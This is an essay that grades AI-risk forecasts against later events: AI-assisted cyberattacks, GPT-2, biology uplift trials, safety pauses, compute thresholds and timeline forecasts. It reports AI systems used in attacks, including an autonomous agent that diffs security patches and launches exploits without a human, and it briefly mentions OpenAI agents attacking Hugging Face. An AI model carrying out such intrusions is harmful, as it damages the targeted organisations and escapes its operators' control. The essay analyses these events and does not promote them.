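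In "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018), Miles Brundage and his colleagues considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. Unless defences improved, they expected AI to expand existing threats by letting more people attack more targets more quickly. They also expected new kinds of attack that humans couldn't carry out unaided, and expected typical attacks to become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. They gave no probabilities, and they then knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI.

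When the five years ran out in February 2023, there was still little to point to. The picture changed later, according to *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported cyberattacks in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI:

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the hacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
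| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 |

The list counts published reports, so some of the growth may come from security firms and journalists paying more attention. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers, and about half have the top grade of evidence. More attention alone probably doesn't explain why the share of cases in which AI did some of the hacking rose from zero to 45% in two years, although reporters may prefer those stories.

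Individual cases support the same conclusion. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) records that some of the break-ins succeeded. A year later, Google's security researchers found a server running a system called exploit_agent. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, then wrote an attack and launched it at sites that hadn't updated. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google as saying this was the first time it had seen attackers do so "without a human in the loop".

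Both companies have a stake in these stories. Two of the 2018 authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, went on to co-found Anthropic, and Google used its report to promote a product called AI Threat Defense. It therefore helps that governments with nothing to sell have issued similar warnings. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI warned in November about ARTEX, a free tool that it said lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). This closely matches Brundage and colleagues' prediction of a wider set of attackers.

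Their prediction of new kinds of attack has less support so far. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said attackers weren't necessarily using new methods, just exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. A partial exception is that criminals now break into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI models, and in the worst cases ran up bills of $1 million before anyone stopped them. Brundage and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that attackers might take over insecure systems to get computing power for further attacks.

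The prediction that attacks would be harder to trace has had mixed results. Google found that the new tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave plenty of evidence. But detecting an attack is easier than finding out who did it, and Google could say only that the operator of exploit_agent wrote comments in Russian and seemed interested in French websites.

Some of the AI attacks were also of poor quality. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker whose manual attacks succeeded but whose AI-led attacks all failed because they couldn't get past login checks. When the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, people posted hundreds of AI-written attacks online that didn't work.

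The 2018 warning about what AI would be able to do should count as a success, though it came true late. The harm is harder to assess. Some of it is certainly real, such as the unauthorised payments reported in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). But criminals robbed banks online before they had AI, and nobody knows how many of these attacks they would have managed without it. The report's scenarios about physical attacks have held up less well. For example, no one is known to have carried out the attack it described in which a bomb in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister.

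### The model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write realistic paragraphs of text, and refused to release the full version. People feared that it would produce fake news (Synced, 2019). OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" but added that it wasn't sure it had made the right decision. This case also belongs to the field because Jack Clark ran policy at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had given the company $30 million.

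OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that people in a Cornell survey rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.07 for a version less than a quarter of the size. It also reports that researchers had trained the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but that after nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

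OpenAI was right about what the model could do but apparently wrong to fear that people would do much harm with it. It seems unlikely that the delay prevented the harm, because other groups released even larger language models during those months and OpenAI didn't report a wave of misuse from those either.

OpenAI made a second prediction in the summer of 2019 that has held up better. It wrote in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) that the problems with large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". In November it added that misuse would become more likely as the models' text became more reliable. Neither statement gave a date or a number, so they deserve only a little credit, but by 2024 hackers working for several governments were using ChatGPT.

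The sceptics made claims about GPT-2 too. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that many academics who worked on language said the model was nothing special, and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it private except to get publicity. The first claim looks weak now that we know what GPT-2's successors can do. The second is about motive, and the lack of misuse doesn't prove it, because a company can sincerely worry about something that turns out to be harmless.

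### Biological weapons

The strongest early warning about AI and biology came from a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023. Emily Soice and colleagues gave students with no scientific background an hour with several chatbots. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". That July, Dario Amodei told the US Senate there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could "fill in all the missing pieces", enabling many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He gave a time frame, but "substantial" could mean almost any probability.

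*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first good test of whether AI gives novices laboratory skills. The test began in June 2025, just before Amodei's window opened. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups tried to teach themselves the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

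The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI made a difference. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, and a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling. The group with AI got further, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the range of uncertainty (0.74 to 2.62) included no benefit.

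The result is therefore evidence against the claim that chatbots had already made such skills available to anyone. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's claim, because he was talking about models up to a year newer. No comparable trial with 2026 models has been published, so the best evidence about those models comes from their developers. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. This differs from the claim about novices, since a well-resourced group already has people with laboratory experience. Outsiders also have to take much of Anthropic's assessment on trust.

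One of the trial's two senior authors also works for METR, which The Stanford Review treats as part of the effective altruist network. The trial's result was not alarming, so its publication is evidence that the network does not publish only alarming results.

### Safety commitments under competition

Researchers in this field have long argued that companies racing to build advanced AI will neglect safety. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, all then connected with the Future of Humanity Institute, published a mathematical model of such a race. Each team in the model can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and adding more teams can make a disaster more likely. The model describes what would happen under certain assumptions and doesn't predict what any real company will do or when. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues likewise called a "race to the bottom" on safety a real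 and urgent threat, but left it outside the scope of their report.

A modern version of the claim is that companies will back out of voluntary commitments when competitors catch up. The best evidence for it came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, so competition clearly had something to do with the change.

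But six months later companies did pause. In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and shelved the release of one of them. A prediction that no company would ever slow down while its rivals kept going would have been wrong.

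These pauses don't show that voluntary commitments work, either. They were short, and they followed incidents that could cost the companies a great deal. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack that November, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public. OpenAI denied the accusations, according to Khaama Press. A company that stops after an accident, under threat of lawsuits, may still break a promise to stop before one. The claim about competition looks partly right, but it's impossible to say how right because it included no estimate of how often commitments would fail.

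### Computing power as a warning sign

Brundage and colleagues also asked in 2018 when it might make sense to monitor AI hardware. By 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, had recommended that regulators use the computing power spent on training a model as a first filter for models that need closer attention. They warned against relying on computing power alone. The European Union's AI Act, adopted that year, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

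A recommendation isn't true or false, but this one rests on a factual premise, that the most capable models will be the ones that took the most computing power to train. A Chinese company, DeepSeek, tested that premise in the winter of 2024–25. A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six calculations per parameter (the adjustable numbers in a model) for each word fragment of training text. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion word fragments:

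> 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the computing power that sets the European threshold. Yet R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several math and coding tests.

The filter missed a model close to the frontier less than a year after the law passed. European regulators can also designate models below the threshold, the kind of backup the researchers had called for. It is unknown whether the miss led to any harm. But if it was a mistake, it let too many models through, which isn't the error one would expect from people who exaggerate danger.

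### How fast AI would improve

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the field's most famous forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over all coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at everything, by the end of that year.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a development the AI 2027 scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months. At that speed, the final rapid advance to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. One clear error was the prediction that the best model would score 85% on a coding test called SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Real models improved more slowly.

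People who grade themselves tend to be generous, but this group preferred a lower figure, averaged over categories, because it thought this was a better guide. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that the average over individual predictions was higher, at 75%, and the median was 84%. In a later update, the group raised its estimate of the overall pace to about 75%.

The grade also depends on the starting point. The scenario assumed that AI was already speeding up programmers' work in early 2025, but a METR study that summer found that experienced programmers were slower with it. Someone at the AI Futures Project argued in a comment that progress during 2025 was therefore faster than the grade implies, since it began from a lower level. This is fair, but it would mean that the group had overestimated what AI could already do when it published the scenario.

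Other experts made the opposite error of underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys several hundred experts, including people at RAND, CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Scores rose so quickly after the survey closed that the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

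An older tournament by the same institute allows a direct comparison between worried experts and sceptics. In 2022, participants forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Under Brier's rule, the superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups were badly wrong, and the more sceptical group was slightly worse. A single question is weak evidence of how good their forecasts of catastrophe are.

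In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked for an effective altruist foundation and on safety research at OpenAI, published a series of essays predicting AGI by 2027. A two-year scorecard on the EA Forum, titled *Situational Awareness* after the essays, leaves that prediction open. It marks him wrong for expecting that freely available models would fall behind and that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead. In mid-2026 Chinese models were only about three to six months behind, at a fraction of the price.

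For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate alone doesn't measure skill, because a forecaster can get every prediction right by predicting only what everybody expects.

### The sceptics' predictions

Sceptics' claims are hard to score because they rarely come with dates. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a fairly precise one in a podcast interview in January 2022. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it, and that no model trained only on text would ever learn this, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, chatbots were answering that question correctly. LeCun might reply that they still don't understand tables the way a child does, but he chose the example, so it is a fair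 test of his claim.

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of language models, made a bet with Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2018 report. They listed ten tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. On those terms, Brundage should expect to lose money unless he has at least a 91% chance of winning. More bets like this would make it easier to judge both camps.

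### Do the errors lean towards alarm?

If donors' money had pushed the field towards alarm, its mistakes should mostly overstate the danger. Industry money should have the opposite effect. This test doesn't require anyone to know a researcher's motives, only which way each mistake went. Here are six of them:

| Claim | What went wrong | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 was too risky to release (2019) | No strong evidence of misuse | Too alarmed |
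| Chatbots give novices the skills to make dangerous viruses (2023) | No clear effect with mid-2025 models | Too alarmed |
| *AI 2027*'s pace of progress (2025) | Reality ran at about 65% to 75% of it | Too alarmed |
| Training compute picks out the most capable models (2024) | DeepSeek got close to the frontier below the threshold | Too relaxed |
| Freely available models will fall behind (2024) | They stayed within months of the frontier | Too relaxed |
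| The median expert's forecast for hard programming problems (2025) | Models improved much faster | Too relaxed |

The six errors split evenly between overstating and understating the danger. A strong bias towards alarm would usually produce a less even split, but six cases are too few to rule one out. They would be convincing evidence of bias only if all six overstated the danger, because an unbiased field would produce at least five such errors about 11% of the time by chance. Even if funding tilted the field so that 80% of its errors overstated the danger, all six would do so only 26% of the time. With 20 errors, 15 overstatements would be convincing, and a field with that much bias would produce at least 15 about 80% of the time.

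The entries are also debatable. The expert panel included many people from outside the field, and someone who thinks freely available AI is good wouldn't classify Aschenbrenner's mistake as relaxed. A different author could easily have picked six other cases and got a lopsided result.

More cases would not solve every problem, because a sensible warning often looks like a false alarm. If researchers correctly give each of ten separate disasters a 10% chance, about nine won't happen, and someone who simply counted would say the researchers were wrong nine times out of ten. That count is fair only for people who said that something would probably happen. Judging other forecasters means checking whether about 10% of the events they gave a 10% chance happened, which takes dozens of numerical forecasts.

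Researchers who fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm will also overestimate danger more often, even if nobody pays them. That may partly explain why OpenAI held back GPT-2.

The most serious limitation is that nearly all of the scorable cases concern what AI can do. Critics and defenders of the field disagree more about harm, as the two sides did in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. A donor's fears could also affect an estimate of harm more easily, because there are so few tests to correct it. Of the six errors, only the one about GPT-2 was mainly about harm, and it was in the direction critics would expect.

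### What hits and misses say about money

A correct prediction doesn't show that the people who made it were unbiased. The imaginary company that passed all 1,000 of its safeguards, whatever the tests found, was right about the 300 that worked. An organisation that warned about every new technology would likewise have been right about AI and cyberattacks. Before crediting Brundage and colleagues with good judgement, we would want to know that they would have stayed quiet if the evidence had been weaker. They hedged, admitted that they knew of no such attacks, and expected AI to help defenders too, which is some evidence that they would have.

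A wrong prediction also doesn't show that money was to blame. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance at the Mathematical Olympiad had no obvious financial reason to think it would fail, and were probably just surprised, like almost everyone else. LeCun worked for a company that would rather people weren't afraid of AI, but plenty of academics without such an employer shared his view of language models in 2022.

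OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 shows how little we can learn about the cause of an error from a single case. A critic of philanthropy could say that OpenAI exaggerated the danger because it had taken money from a donor who feared AI. Many academics at the time said it did so for publicity, which is a commercial motive. OpenAI's staff may also have never seen a machine write that well and not known what would happen next. We would expect the same announcement and the same lack of misuse under all three explanations, so the outcome gives us no reason to prefer one.
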